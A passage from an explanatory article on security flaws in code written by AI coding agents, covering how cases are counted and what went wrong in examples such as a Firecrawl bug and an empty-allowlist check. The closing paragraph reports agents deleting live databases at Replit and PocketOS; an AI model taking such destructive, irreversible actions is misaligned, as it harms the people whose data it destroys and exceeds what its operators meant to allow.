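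The count can also include flaws that agents didn't introduce. If an agent reformats an old file, Git may name the agent's commit as the source of a flaw that a person wrote years earlier. The language model is supposed to reject such cases, but it can make mistakes. Labels can also mislead, because a person may have written the faulty line in a commit that names Claude as co-author. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which uses similar labels, warns that tool names can match the names of real people.

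The number of cases has grown quickly. Georgia Tech's April 2026 article *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 cases for 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* breaks the 56 down into six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March.

This doesn't mean that AI-written code became less secure, since there was also much more of it. Khosravani and Mockus found that, among projects with at least one labelled AI commit, the AI share of activity rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* also shows that the monthly number of published vulnerabilities of all kinds has risen since 2017 and began to rise faster in October 2022, before coding agents came into use.

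The count doesn't show which tool is safest either. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Georgia Tech points out that they also leave the clearest labels.

### Where the fault lay in individual cases

Individual cases can't show how common a problem is, but they can show what went wrong. A bug in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, was a coding mistake that even a basic test would have caught. The agent Devin was trying to undo an accidental change to a setting called `cache`. In simplified form, it left this function:

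```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, *, max_urls=None):
    return await self.async_generate_llms_text(
        url, max_urls=max_urls, cache=cache)
```

The function uses `cache` without defining it, so every call stops the program with an error. According to Liu and colleagues, 42 days passed before a maintainer fixed the bug. A test that called the function once would have failed.

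The flaws in OpenClaw were also in the code, but most of them would have been harder to notice. The Georgia Tech dashboard attributes several to Claude Code. In one, the owner could restrict the agent to a list of approved users, but if the list was empty, the program let in everyone with access to the chat service. This constructed check has the same fault:

```python
def is_allowed(sender_id, allowed_ids):
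    if not allowed_ids:
        return True
    return sender_id in allowed_ids
```

Real projects have released the same kinds of flaws that the benchmarks test for. One flaw was in code that works for every list with a name on it, so to catch it a reviewer would have to ask what should happen when the list is empty. Another let an attacker write files outside the intended directory, as in the ZIP importer. A third let an attacker make the program send requests to the internal network, as in the web-page feature.

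Anthropic, the maker of Claude's C Compiler, says it can compile a version of Linux that boots. Liu and colleagues count 3,957 commits by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks, and doubt that anyone could have reviewed all of it thoroughly. In the outside inspection described earlier, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that the compiler often accepted invalid programs. Both can be true, because Linux consists of valid code and compiling it doesn't test whether the compiler rejects mistakes. The lack of tests for this was therefore as much at fault as the code.

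SIG describes a worse result, in which agents built a system in a week for €10 million to €15 million in AI fees. SIG judged the code nearly unmaintainable. Lagonsin's article does not name the system's owner or include the owner's account, so it gives only SIG's judgement.

Other incidents have little to do with the quality of the code. LeadDev mentions agents that deleted live databases at Replit and PocketOS. An agent can do this only if it has access to the database, so the main fault lies in its permissions. A read-only account or a required approval could have prevented the damage.
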